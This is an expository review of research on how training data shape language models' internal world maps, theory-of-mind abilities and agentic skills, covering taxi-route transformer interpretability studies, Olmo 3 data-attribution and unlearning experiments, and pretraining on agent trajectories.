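Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found a faithful map. For each intersection v, they averaged the model's activity whenever a route was there and subtracted the average over all intersections:

uᵥ = cᵥ − c̄

The result, uᵥ, is the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position on a new route, the researchers checked which intersection's average was closest to the model's current activity. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

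To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed its internal representation of the taxi's location without changing the text. They chose two intersections next to the destination that require different final moves, such as north from one and west from the other. When the text put the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature and added the second's. The model then chose the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and adding random features worked only 8% of the time.

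The map also includes the streets. Linear probes used the model's activity on a route to predict which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections the probes had not been trained on.

The model keeps a running record of its position. When the researchers erased position information from earlier points on routes of about 30 moves, accuracy at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the record of the taxi's moves had almost no effect, so the model doesn't recalculate its position from the full list of directions.

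### The goal compass

A map shows which moves are legal but not which of them lead to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate representation for this, which they call the goal compass. They sorted points on routes into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged the model's activity in each group, and combined the averages μ_b into two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

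Here θ_b is the direction at the centre of group b. The two axes work like east–west and north–south on a compass, so the angle of the model's activity relative to them gives the direction of the destination. On new routes, the median error was 18.1 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether the compass affects the route. When they set the compass to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi travelled that way, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees over 12 moves. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the model reached only 23% of destinations that were 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%. Removing two random axes instead made no difference.

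This is a simple goal representation, since it encodes where the outcome is and steers the model's output toward it. It doesn't require latent planning, just as a driver can follow a compass without planning any later turns.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a direction in the model's activity that controls how much it wanders. A model trained on random walks takes looping routes that average 3.72 times the length of the shortest path. Pushing its activity along this direction cut that ratio to 1.26, while the share of routes that reached the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. As with the chess model's skill, the model had the ability to travel efficiently but didn't use it by default, because efficient routes were rare in its training data.

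### Why a model with a good map leaves the road

Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's impossible streets to interference, which could produce them even if the model has a good map. The model has to fit 4,516 intersection features into a space where 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variation, so many features overlap. Usually the signal for the true intersection is strong enough to prevent errors. When it weakens, another intersection's feature can become more active, and the model may then choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. In more than a quarter of the illegal moves, the true signal had become so weak that the strongest competing feature hardly overlapped with it, so overlap alone doesn't explain every error.

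The model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar features. When it slightly misplaces a taxi, it can therefore often still choose a legal move and recover the taxi's position afterwards.

Serious errors occur mostly in situations that training almost never covered. The routes used to reconstruct the maps typically joined points 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. On such routes, a taxi may have made 60 moves and still be at least 20 moves from its destination. Points like this make up only 0.1% of ordinary training routes and 5.4% of the test routes, but they produced 57.4% of the illegal moves in the test.

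This also casts doubt on the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The model placed both routes at the right intersection every time. The failures arose later, as the model worked through long continuations. When the researchers changed only the destination, moving it further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

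Strengthening the correct intersection's feature after every move cut the share of test routes with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%, but the share that failed under heavy detours fell only from 36.9% to 28.1%. Weak position signals therefore seem to explain most of the impossible streets, but much of the model's trouble with detours remains unexplained.

### Direction without a map

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the other two models. In the table, compass error is the angle between the direction they imposed and the direction the taxi then took. In the detour test, they forced the model to make its least likely legal move up to three-quarters of the time, while making sure it could still reach the destination.

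| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Compass error | Reached the destination despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

Models trained on efficient, goal-seeking routes learned a usable sense of direction but a poor map, while the random-walk model also learned a usable map from its more varied routes. The conclusion of Vafa and colleagues largely holds for the models trained on shortest paths.

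A likely reason is that the shortest path between two points is fixed. Once a model has read the origin and destination, it can in principle predict every turn without a general record of how the streets connect. Drivers on shortest paths also never take a street that leads away from their destination, so the data contain little evidence about what would happen if they did. By contrast, a random walk can take any street at any time, so a model can predict which turns are possible only if it knows the intersection.

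The phrase "poor map" needs some qualification, because the shortest-path model does contain information about its position. Vafa and colleagues used a trained probe to read the current intersection from the model with 91% accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues used averages instead, and in a separate comparison on that model, a probe was right 92.3% of the time and averages only 53.9%. It's much less clear that the model has a connected map it can use. Probes for where each street leads were right only 23.5% of the time, and editing the position produced the expected move in 26.8% of cases, compared with over 80% for models trained on random walks.

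### Were the comparisons fair?

The random walks were not free of goals, because their sequences also began with a destination, namely the place where the walk happened to end. Knowing the end of a walk makes its steps more predictable. Consider a walk along a straight line, with n steps left and an end point d places to the right. It must contain (n + d)/2 steps to the right, and any of the remaining steps is equally likely to come next, so

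P(next step is to the right) = (n + d) / 2n

If d is 4, the probability is 0.55 with 40 steps left, 0.70 with 10 left and 1 with 4 left. So a wanderer whose end point is known looks like a weak version of the seeker from the earlier example. This explains how random walks could teach a model a goal compass. It also means the experiment compares efficient routes to a stated destination with varied ones, not records that have goals with records that don't.

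The shortest-path model was also smaller than the random-walk model and trained for about 12 hours instead of up to 48. The shorter training matters because the two abilities develop at different speeds. Beckmann and colleagues followed a random-walk model through 300,000 training steps. After 1,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens, its compass error had already fallen to 24.6 degrees, but it could reliably identify only 8.8% of intersections. The shortest-path model had similar figures, so more training on more routes might have improved its map.

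The noisy-shortest-path model is a better comparison. It was as large as the random-walk model and trained on more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, yet its map was almost as poor as the shortest-path model's. But it trained on fewer distinct routes, with 31 million repeated five times, while the random-walk model trained on 91 million once each. Coverage includes the number of distinct routes, so it's difficult to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity here.

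### Random walks without a destination

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a model on random walks with no stated destination. They used grids of 16 squares and gave the squares new names in every example, so the model had to work out each layout from the text. Another model of the same size read a tour that visited every square once, then had to write the shortest path between two squares.

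The random-walk model formed a map. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a linear probe could recover the squares' coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. From that layer on, the model could still complete loops of up to 12 moves when the researchers erased the activity at all earlier direction words, such as "EAST". When they erased it in the earliest layers, the model failed on all but the simplest loops. The shortest-path model depended on the direction words throughout its layers.

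The models also differed on grids of 25 squares, which were larger than any in training. The random-walk model predicted a legal next step 98.3% of the time, while the shortest-path model solved 3.6% of routes from one edge to the opposite one. These scores aren't directly comparable, since finding a shortest path is harder than finding a legal step. The shortest-path model also had less to learn from, because its training loss covered only the path, not the tour, and the path averaged four squares.

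So a map can form without a stated destination, but the experiment didn't test whether this model could reach one. Baumgartner and colleagues also continued training the shortest-path model on problems that came with random walks instead of neat tours. The model learned to solve more than 97% of them but still relied on the direction words. If this happens in larger models too, varied data added late in training may improve a model's results without changing its method.

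### Keeping the goal and adding variety

Records don't have to be random to cover a map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a way to generate routes that all lead to a goal but vary more than shortest paths do:

1. For each pair of points, include several of the shortest routes instead of only the best one.
2. For some pairs, block an intersection on the best route and add the shortest way around it.
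3. For others, make the first move a wrong turn, then add the shortest route from there.

The wrong turns resemble the written mistakes that helped Llama learn to search in the study by Gandhi and colleagues. They show what to do in situations a perfect driver would never face.

The training objective can also make up for some of what the data lack. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained two models of 8 million parameters on the same 100,000 solved mazes. One learned by next-token prediction, while the other learned to fill in a randomly chosen share of the tokens, which could be many steps ahead or behind. On new 20-by-20 mazes, the next-token model found the correct path 20.6% of the time, and the other model found it every time. The models differed somewhat in design, but Nolte and colleagues had given the next-token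 model the design that worked better for it. A model can therefore learn much more about navigation from efficient solutions than it does through next-token prediction.

### From closed worlds to web text

Manhattan has a fixed set of intersections, and each move always has the same result. Each street also appears about 450,000 times on average in the random walks (the number of moves divided by the number of streets), compared with about 11,000 in the shortest paths. Few situations described on the web could be covered nearly as thoroughly, and the text usually leaves out much of what a reader would need to reconstruct them.

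Web text also resembles purposeful play more than random walks. People write about things they did for a reason, and they often leave out failed attempts, as Gandhi and colleagues found for mathematics. So if coverage alone determined what models learn, they would learn more from web text about how events usually go than about what would happen if someone did something unusual.

Some older language models show signs of this kind of weakness. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged the same further statements possible in only 21% of cases. But this is a version of the compression test, which a model can fail even when it represents the situation correctly, and nobody examined these models' internals to check. The blurred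 internal map that Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B is more direct evidence, though it comes from a single kind of grid.

Human chess games may be the closest of these records to web text. Millions of people with different levels of skill pursue their own aims and make different mistakes without explaining their moves, yet 16 million of their games were enough for a model to learn to track the board accurately. Everyday situations have looser rules than chess, but there are far more records of them. If coverage matters in the same way for everyday situations, a model should track common ones well and unusual ones poorly, even with a very large corpus. Researchers could test this by training models on sets of stories that differ in how often characters take unlikely actions but match in number and length.

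## What do dialogue and fiction contribute?

People in a story or a conversation usually know different things, so a model that predicts what they will say or do has to keep track of who knows what. In chess, by contrast, a single record of the position is enough to predict legal moves, because both players can see the whole board.

### A message that Maya doesn't hear

Tom watches Maya hang up her coat with her keys in the pocket. Later, while she is in the shower, he moves the keys to a drawer and calls out to tell her, but she can't hear him over the water. When she is ready to leave, she searches the coat.

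| What happens | Where the keys are | Where Maya thinks they are | Where Tom thinks she will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya hangs up her coat | coat | coat | coat |
| Tom moves the keys | drawer | coat | coat |
| Tom calls out, but Maya doesn't hear | drawer | coat | drawer |
| Maya searches the coat, and Tom tells her again | drawer | drawer | drawer |

To predict that Tom will say "But I told you!", a model needs to represent both Maya's false belief about the keys and Tom's false belief about what she believes. Their goals matter too. Maya searches because she wants to leave. Tom speaks up because he wants to help, and his words change what she does next.

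A narrator can state that Maya didn't hear. A transcript might contain only "But I told you!" and "When?", so a reader would have to work out the misunderstanding. Beliefs may therefore be easier to learn about from fiction, while dialogue gives more practice at inferring them. In both cases, training to predict the text pushes the model to learn about beliefs, as in Andreas's argument about authors.

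### Sorting Olmo 3's corpus into 576 bins

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, which they later retitled *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, looked for the documents that help Olmo 3 7B answer questions about people. They worked in five steps:

1. They removed duplicates from the pretraining corpus, which left about 1.26 billion documents.
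2. Classifiers sorted the web pages and PDFs, 87% of the total, into 24 topics and 24 formats. This gave 576 bins, such as "social life" in the format "Q&A forum".
3. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, so that rare kinds of text were as easy to measure as common ones.
4. They used TrackStar to score how strongly each of these 5.7 million documents supported the right answers on four tests.
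5. They averaged the scores in each bin, subtracted the mean of all bins and divided by the standard deviation. A bin with a score of zero is average, and one with a negative score helps less than average.

The sorting also gives a first estimate of how much fiction the corpus contains. The bin for creative writing on the topic of literature, which includes stories, novel chapters and poems, holds 2.2% of the sorted tokens and is the third largest of the 576. Creative writing on other topics adds to this share.

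The four tests differ by subject (social or scientific) and by whether they test reasoning or knowledge. SocialIQA tests social reasoning with questions about everyday situations, such as what someone wants or will do next. The other three test knowledge of social science, reasoning about science, and knowledge of science and mathematics (STEM).

| Test | Correlation with SocialIQA across bins | Most helpful format |
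|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | Customer support |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | Documentation |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 0.22 | Documentation |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | Documentation |

The other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. So knowledge of social science drew on much the same text as knowledge of physics, while reasoning about people drew on different text. The two reasoning tests also differed more from each other than the two knowledge tests did. The largest difference between topics was 0.91 for reasoning and 0.63 for knowledge.

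### Is it really literature that helps?

Among topics, literature favoured SocialIQA over ARC-Challenge most strongly, with a lead of 0.91. The "literature" topic covers criticism, linguistics, philosophy and other humanities, so this lead isn't clear evidence for fiction. Stories belong to the "creative writing" format, which scored close to average for SocialIQA.

Most of the literature result also comes from one unusual bin, customer support pages about literature. Matlin and colleagues describe these as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers about book clubs, averaging 245 words. The bin scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. A topic's score is an average over 24 formats, so this bin contributes (16.0 + 1.9)/24, or about 0.75, of literature's 0.91 lead. Without it, the lead would be about 0.17.

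The bin affects the broader finding less. Recalculating from the published scores without it raises SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to roughly 0.35, still far below 0.76. SocialIQA does seem to draw on different text from the other tests, but the evidence that this text is literature is weak. The bin also holds only about 10 million of the corpus's more than 2 trillion tokens, and its score measures how much a typical document helps, not how much the whole bin contributed to the model.

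The 20 most helpful bins for SocialIQA divide evenly between personal or conversational text and formal text such as technical documentation. One of the conversational bins contains forum questions about family, friends and relationships. Words for mental states are about three times as common there as in the corpus overall.

*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), by Ai2, the institute that built Olmo, also reports that dialogue-rich text influenced both reasoning tests more than the knowledge tests. On ARC-Challenge, however, the book-club bin scored −0.8 on questions the model got right and −6.8 on those it got wrong, both below average.

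### Making the model forget

Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to check whether high-scoring documents matter. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it predicts chosen documents badly but still predicts other text well. The researchers stopped once the model predicted the chosen documents no better than it had originally predicted scrambled versions of them.

For each of the 24 topics, they unlearned the 200 documents that most influenced a test and compared the effect with that of unlearning random documents from the same topic. They did this with three random seeds, which gave 72 comparisons per test.

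| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents (median, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clearly positive. The original paper describes random sets of the same size as the influential ones, but the team's data release, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents for every 200 influential ones. If the release is correct, the comparison was stricter than the paper describes, because the larger random sets had more chance to do damage.

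SocialIQA scores may also just be easier to lower. When the researchers unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge in a separate experiment, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.8 on SocialIQA. So the drop in SocialIQA scores doesn't by itself show that the forgotten documents had taught the model about people. Unlearning also can't show what the model would have learned from other text if those documents had never been in the corpus.

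The map may not fit other models. Matlin and colleagues have also run the unlearning test on Comma and DCLM-Baseline, two open models trained on different corpora, but they limit the conclusions above to Olmo 3 and its own data.

### Hints, faux pas and false beliefs

To test understanding of false beliefs, which SocialIQA doesn't specifically cover, Matlin and colleagues used ToMBench, which tests theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people). They had the model unlearn text about social life, then tested it on hints, faux pas and "strange stories", in which people don't mean what they literally say.

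Accuracy on these three tests fell by about 24 points more than in a control run, or by 12 points with the paper's main scoring method. Unlearning text about science and mathematics had almost no effect. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on three tests with three seeds each. Social life also had not stood out in the influence scores as especially important for ToMBench.

Performance on simple false-belief questions, such as where Maya will look for her keys, was unaffected, possibly because a model can track beliefs much as it tracks objects. Prakash and colleagues found a mechanism in Llama that tags characters and objects by their order of appearance, which requires no knowledge of friendship or embarrassment.

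Another possible explanation is that models have learned what false-belief tests look like. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the earlier Olmo 2 models through training. Their scores on false-belief and true-belief questions diverged during pretraining, and midtraining made little difference. Small models did worse on false-belief questions, as one would expect, but larger models did worse on the true-belief versions. That would make sense if the larger models had learned that stories of this type usually end with someone being wrong. According to the paper, testing such explanations would require pretraining on a corpus without the standard test formats.

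### Do conversation and belief tracking share machinery?

Conversation often depends on pragmatics, the part of meaning that comes from context. When Maya says "I can't find my keys", Tom has to understand that she is asking for help. If a model uses the same internal mechanisms to infer what a speaker intends as it does to track characters' false beliefs, learning from either dialogue or stories could help it understand the other.

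In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared this possibility with the alternative that models learn the two skills separately. They gave 48 models 22 sets of questions on theory of mind and 16 on pragmatics. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.68). Better models usually do better on most tests, so the researchers also checked whether general language ability could explain the link. Theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of grammar and logical inference did.

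They then looked inside the models:

1. They wrote stories that require reasoning about mental states, and control stories that don't.
2. They recorded each unit's activity just before the model had to answer.
3. They identified the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story.
4. They used causal experiments to test whether the models rely on shared units for both skills.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared machinery "suggestive", and their unlearning results only partly support it. If the model used entirely the same machinery for hints and false beliefs, damaging its ability to handle hints should have lowered its false-belief scores, but they didn't fall. The false-belief questions may have been easy enough for the damaged model to answer, or the two skills may overlap only in part. The researchers also didn't vary the training data, so their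 study can't show whether dialogue or fiction produced the shared units.

### When does a model learn to converse?

Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, tested five Pythia models before and after fine-tuning on conversations. They took 10,000 conversations from each of three datasets and had GPT-4 rate the models' replies. These are the average ratings for taking turns properly and for recognising what the user wants:

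| Parameters | Turn-taking, before | Turn-taking, after | Recognising intent, before | Recognising intent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.02 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 410 million | 1.24 | 5.08 | 1.09 | 4.45 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.11 | 6.36 | 1.06 | 6.37 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.79 | 6.50 | 1.65 | 6.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.82 | 7.25 | 1.75 | 7.56 |

Without fine-tuning, even the largest model was a poor conversational partner. In the two smallest models, fine-tuning improved turn-taking more than it improved recognition of intent. That difference may not mean much. The two ratings correlated at 0.93 across replies, so GPT-4 may mostly have been rating overall quality. The study also used only finished base models, so it doesn't show when during pretraining the underlying skills formed.

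A base model may understand a conversation even if its own replies are rated poorly. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain why a speaker had chosen one reply over another. In one example, a colleague who is asked about going to the gym can admit to slacking lately or joke that Fridays are always for the gym. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10 when given a prompt designed to get useful answers from them. After further training on examples and preferences, models generally scored 8 or more.

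These models were newer than Pythia and the task was different, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a model can learn a good deal about speakers' intentions from pretraining text before it learns to take part in a conversation.

### Dialogue and questions about the same people

Comparing dialogue with other text is difficult because the subject usually changes along with the format. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, created data that could avoid this problem. They simulated people talking to an assistant and kept a hidden record of each person's state, including goals, mood and current concerns. At every turn:

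1. The simulator updates the person's state from the conversation so far.
2. It writes the person's next message to fit that state.
3. An "Oracle" assistant, which has access to the hidden state, writes a reply.

The researchers turned these interactions into two kinds of training data. The dialogue version pairs each conversation with the Oracle's reply, and the question-and-answer version has questions about the person, such as what they would prefer. The model in training doesn't receive the hidden state in either version, so it has to learn from the visible text.

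Training on both versions together made three models better at adapting to users' preferences. Qwen2.5-7B gained 33.4 points on one test of written replies. Effects on theory of mind were less consistent. On BigToM, a set of questions about characters' beliefs and actions, Qwen gained 13 points at predicting beliefs. Olmo 3 got worse on both BigToM tasks but improved on another test.

These gains come from the combined data, so it is unclear whether dialogue or questions helped more. Training on each version separately, with the same number of tokens, would help answer that. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned instruction-tuned models that had already learned from trillions of tokens. Their results show what such data can add at that stage, but not what dialogue contributes when a base model learns from scratch.

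### Characters' plans and the model's own

A model can represent Maya's plan without planning anything itself, so better answers about characters aren't evidence of better planning.

Olmo 3 doesn't always connect a character's belief to what the character does next. Matlin and colleagues tested it on SimpleToM, a set of short stories about what people know. It correctly answered 68.5% of questions about mental states but only 49.3% of questions about what the person would do. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

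Dialogue has a closer connection to planning, because a speaker often chooses words for their effect on someone else. A negotiator might hide how much she wants a deal to get a better price. In tests based on negotiations, Olmo 3 correctly answered 43% of questions about the speakers' desires and beliefs, compared with 20% for guessing. But these questions only test whether the model can follow a negotiation, so they don't show whether it can conduct one by working out how the other side will respond.

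None of these studies pretrained a model on data without fiction or dialogue, and none separated stories about people pursuing goals from other narratives. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which the researchers applied to whole topics or to influential documents within them. A topic such as social life contains stories about people pursuing goals, but also advice, personal profiles and descriptions of events that nobody planned.

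A better experiment would pretrain models on two versions of the same stories. One version would show how the characters' goals lead to their actions. The other would describe the same events, at the same length, without connecting them to anyone's goals. Researchers could then test the models on false beliefs and separately on planning, using causal interventions like those of Hanna and Ameisen. If the stories with goals improved only the answers about beliefs, the model would have learned about agents from them without becoming a better planner.

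## What changes when the data include records of agents at work?

In trajectory data, a real or simulated environment determines the result of each action, whereas in a story the author decides whether a character's plan works. The trajectory record therefore shows which actions failed and what the agent did next.

### A record of a small repair

Suppose a program keeps track of where things are, and a user complains that it can find "keys" but not "Keys". An agent that can read files, edit them and run tests might leave this record:

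| Thought | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup may need an exact match. Read it first. | Show the function `find` | `return where.get(item, "unknown")` |
| Converting the name to lower case should fix this. | Change `item` to `item.lower()` in `find`, then run the tests | One test fails: `find("Tom's phone")` returns "unknown" instead of "drawer" |
| The program stored that name with a capital T. Store every name in lower case too. | Change `item` to `item.lower()` in `move`, then run the tests | All tests pass |

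The finished program contains two small changes but doesn't show that the first one alone broke something that used to work. Published articles also leave out their authors' attempts. The record shows both the attempts and the order in which the agent learned things.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open agent model called ROME, distinguishes a trajectory like this one from the "instance" the agent works on. An instance consists of a task description, a fixed software environment, and tests that check the answer.

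A model that learns from such a record by next-token prediction has two kinds of text to predict. Let aₜ be the agent's thought and command at step t, rₜ the result, and hₜ everything before that step. The loss on the record is then

−Σ log p(aₜ | hₜ) − Σ log p(rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The first sum falls as the model gets better at predicting the agent, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting the environment. Reducing the second sum therefore encourages the model to represent the consequences of actions. For instance, a model that represents how the program stores names should predict the failed test. If developers leave the results out of the loss, only the first sum remains.

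Failed attempts also take the model into situations that a perfect agent would never face, much as random walks did in the Manhattan experiments.

### Where developers get the records

Some records of agents at work come from human programmers. ROME's developers collected about a million GitHub repositories and paired reviewers' comments on proposed changes with the edits that followed. The pairs record feedback and correction in sequence, but leave out whatever the programmer tried before each edit. They are part of a 100-billion-token corpus that the developers used in both continued pretraining and post-training.

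Some training data come from logs of agents at work. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, reused trajectories discarded in earlier rounds of post-training. The Alice AI Team at Yandex (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, reused trajectories from its own reinforcement learning.

Developers also build environments for agents to work in. The Alice team generated databases with tools for finding, creating, changing and deleting records, then added tasks and scoring rules. On average, a strong model took about 13 steps on the easy tasks and 27 on the hard ones. Four attempts at each task produced 7 billion tokens. Adding tasks in new subject areas helped more than adding similar tasks in the old ones.

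The third source is ordinary text. For their AgentFounder models, Su and colleagues turned web pages into agent data in four steps:

1. They sorted statements from the web by the person, place or thing they were about. Under "Paris" they had visitor numbers for the Louvre, a report on bedbugs and a list of aircraft orders at the 2025 air show.
2. A model combined several statements into a question that described everything indirectly. In this case, the question was which buyer at the air show had placed as many firm orders as options (Riyadh Air).
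3. A model analysed the question and wrote a first action, such as a web search. Nobody ran the search, which kept the cost down.
4. Another model rejected examples whose first action seemed unlikely to find the necessary facts. This raised the share of good examples from 50% to 82%.

These examples show an agent starting work but not what it found. Other converted text contains a whole search. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a small model from Tencent, starts with finished papers and court decisions and uses their citations to infer what the writers must have looked up. It then generates searches that gradually approach those sources, producing over 20 billion tokens. The searches are plausible reconstructions, since nobody knows what the original writers tried. The Alice team likewise converted multistep text into tool-use records, using a method from Xu and colleagues.

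Failed runs need special treatment, because a model that learns to predict failures may also learn to produce them. When a research agent reached a wrong answer, the Youtu team kept the run and added an explanation of the error. For failed programming runs, the team returned to the first important edit or test, generated one alternative action there, and removed the rest of the run.

Su and colleagues rewrote old agent trajectories as sequences of choices. At each step, a model suggests alternatives to what the agent did. The training text lists all the options in random order, followed by the agent's choice and its real result. It ends with whether the agent succeeded, so the model being trained can learn from a failed run without treating it as a success.

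### Getting a base model to act as an agent

Agent software normally assumes a model that follows instructions and keeps up a conversation, which a base model hasn't learned to do. Developers could fine-tune the base model first, but then they would be testing a different model. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found a way round this. Their method, ASAP, which they developed at Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, treats the agent's work as a document to continue:

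1. The document opens with the task and the first three steps of another model's attempt. The researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution.
2. The base model continues the document with a thought and a command.
3. Software runs the command, adds the result to the document, and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps.
4. If the model tries to submit its work before editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, the software adds a short hint. It does this once for each problem, and never suggests an edit.

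The model's parameters never change. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. For each problem, an agent has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass.

Qin and colleagues applied ASAP to successive versions of their own model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its training had five stages, starting with general pretraining. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded after each later stage, with eight attempts per problem. Context length is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

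| Stage | Data | Context length in training | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality text, with questions, answers and instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.15% |
| 3 | Trajectory data for the first time | 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | More trajectory data | 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | More trajectory data | 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

Success nearly tripled in the stage that introduced trajectories (records of agents at work). But that stage also quadrupled the context length, and trajectories are long. To run the stage 2 model on these problems, the researchers had to extend its context beyond its training length. It might have done much better with training on long documents, even without trajectories.

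In the fourth stage, context length quadrupled again while trajectory training continued, and success rose by less than three points, so longer context doesn't always bring a large gain. This is only weak evidence about what caused the earlier gain, because if most attempts fit into 32,000 tokens, the first extension would matter far more than the second. Separating the effect of longer context from that of trajectory training would require a copy of the model given the same amount of training, but on long documents without trajectories.

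### What the model did differently

ASAP keeps every run, so Qin and colleagues could compare what the model did at each stage as well as how often it succeeded.

Before the second stage, the software could read 88.8% of the model's turns, and 79.8% of its tool calls were valid. Afterwards, the figures were 99.4% and 97.1%. The model could therefore write most commands properly before it had trained on any trajectories, presumably helped by the questions and instructions in the first stage, but at that point it solved only a tenth of the problems.

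After the third stage, the model more often used those commands to edit source files on its own (42.9% of runs) and to actively test its work (65.6%). It also got stuck in repetitive loops much less often. The share of runs that produced a usable patch (a set of edits that the software could apply to the project) rose from 36.3% to 63.9%.

The patches were also better. About 28% of usable patches solved the problem at the end of stage 2 (10.15/36.33), and about 43% did at the end of stage 3 (27.30/63.88). If the model had only produced more usable patches of the same quality, its success rate would have reached roughly 18%, not 27%. So a little under half of the gain came from producing usable patches more often, and the rest came from better patches. This split is rough because the extra patches may have been for harder or easier problems.

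Other base models also had difficulty correcting mistakes. Qin and colleagues tested the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5, which made a valid new edit after a failed test only 32% and 28% of the time. The post-trained versions did so 64% and 57% of the time, but they ran in ordinary agent software, so the comparison isn't exact. A base model therefore often fails to write the third row of the keys example, even when it can write the first two.

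Hardly any of the success came from looking up answers. Of the 24,000 runs by six base models, only 17 appeared to search the internet for the official solution.

### Do the gains survive later training?

Developers care more about the finished agent than the base model. Post-training might teach the same skills as earlier trajectory data, in which case the earlier data would only save time. Three projects tested this by giving the same later training to versions of a model trained with and without a stage of agent data.

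Su and colleagues further trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model with 30 billion parameters. They used about 200 billion tokens of agent data and related reasoning text with a context of 32,000 tokens, then 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen agent data with a context of 128,000. They then fine-tuned both the resulting model and the original on three datasets. The further-trained model did better with all three, by an average of about six points over four tests.

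Youtu-LLM is much smaller, with just under 2 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on about 11 trillion tokens. They built 200 billion tokens of trajectory data:

| Type of trajectory | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Programming | 70 billion |
| Web research and report writing | 60 billion |
| Reasoning rewritten as analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary | 25 billion |
| Tool use and planning | 25 billion |
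| Mathematics | 20 billion |

Trajectories made up about 60% of the last stage of pretraining, which had 340 billion tokens. The developers call this stage agentic midtraining.

Yandex's AliceAI base model has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Its last training stage consisted of 280 billion tokens of difficult reasoning problems and agent data. Unlike the model in the ASAP study, it had already trained with a context of 256,000 tokens. The last stage reduced this to 128,000, so longer context can't explain its gains.

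The table gives some of the results after identical later training. The AgentFounder figures are for the fine-tuning dataset that gave the best English search results.

| Model | Test | Without the agent stage | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder | BrowseComp, difficult web searches in English | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| AgentFounder | GAIA, varied tasks for an assistant | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Youtu-LLM | SWE-bench Verified | 12.4% | 17.7% |
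| Youtu-LLM | τ²-bench, conversations with users and tools | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Youtu-LLM | BFCL, function calls | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| AliceAI | SWE-bench Verified | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| AliceAI | DeepPlanning, travel plans | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AliceAI | BFCL, function calls | 67.8% | 69.2% |

So later training didn't erase the advantage. But in each case the model with the agent stage also trained on roughly 300 billion more tokens, and none of the comparisons included a model given the same amount of extra ordinary text. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra training alone. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gain for Youtu-LLM, which had already trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, but the size of the agent data's effect remains uncertain.

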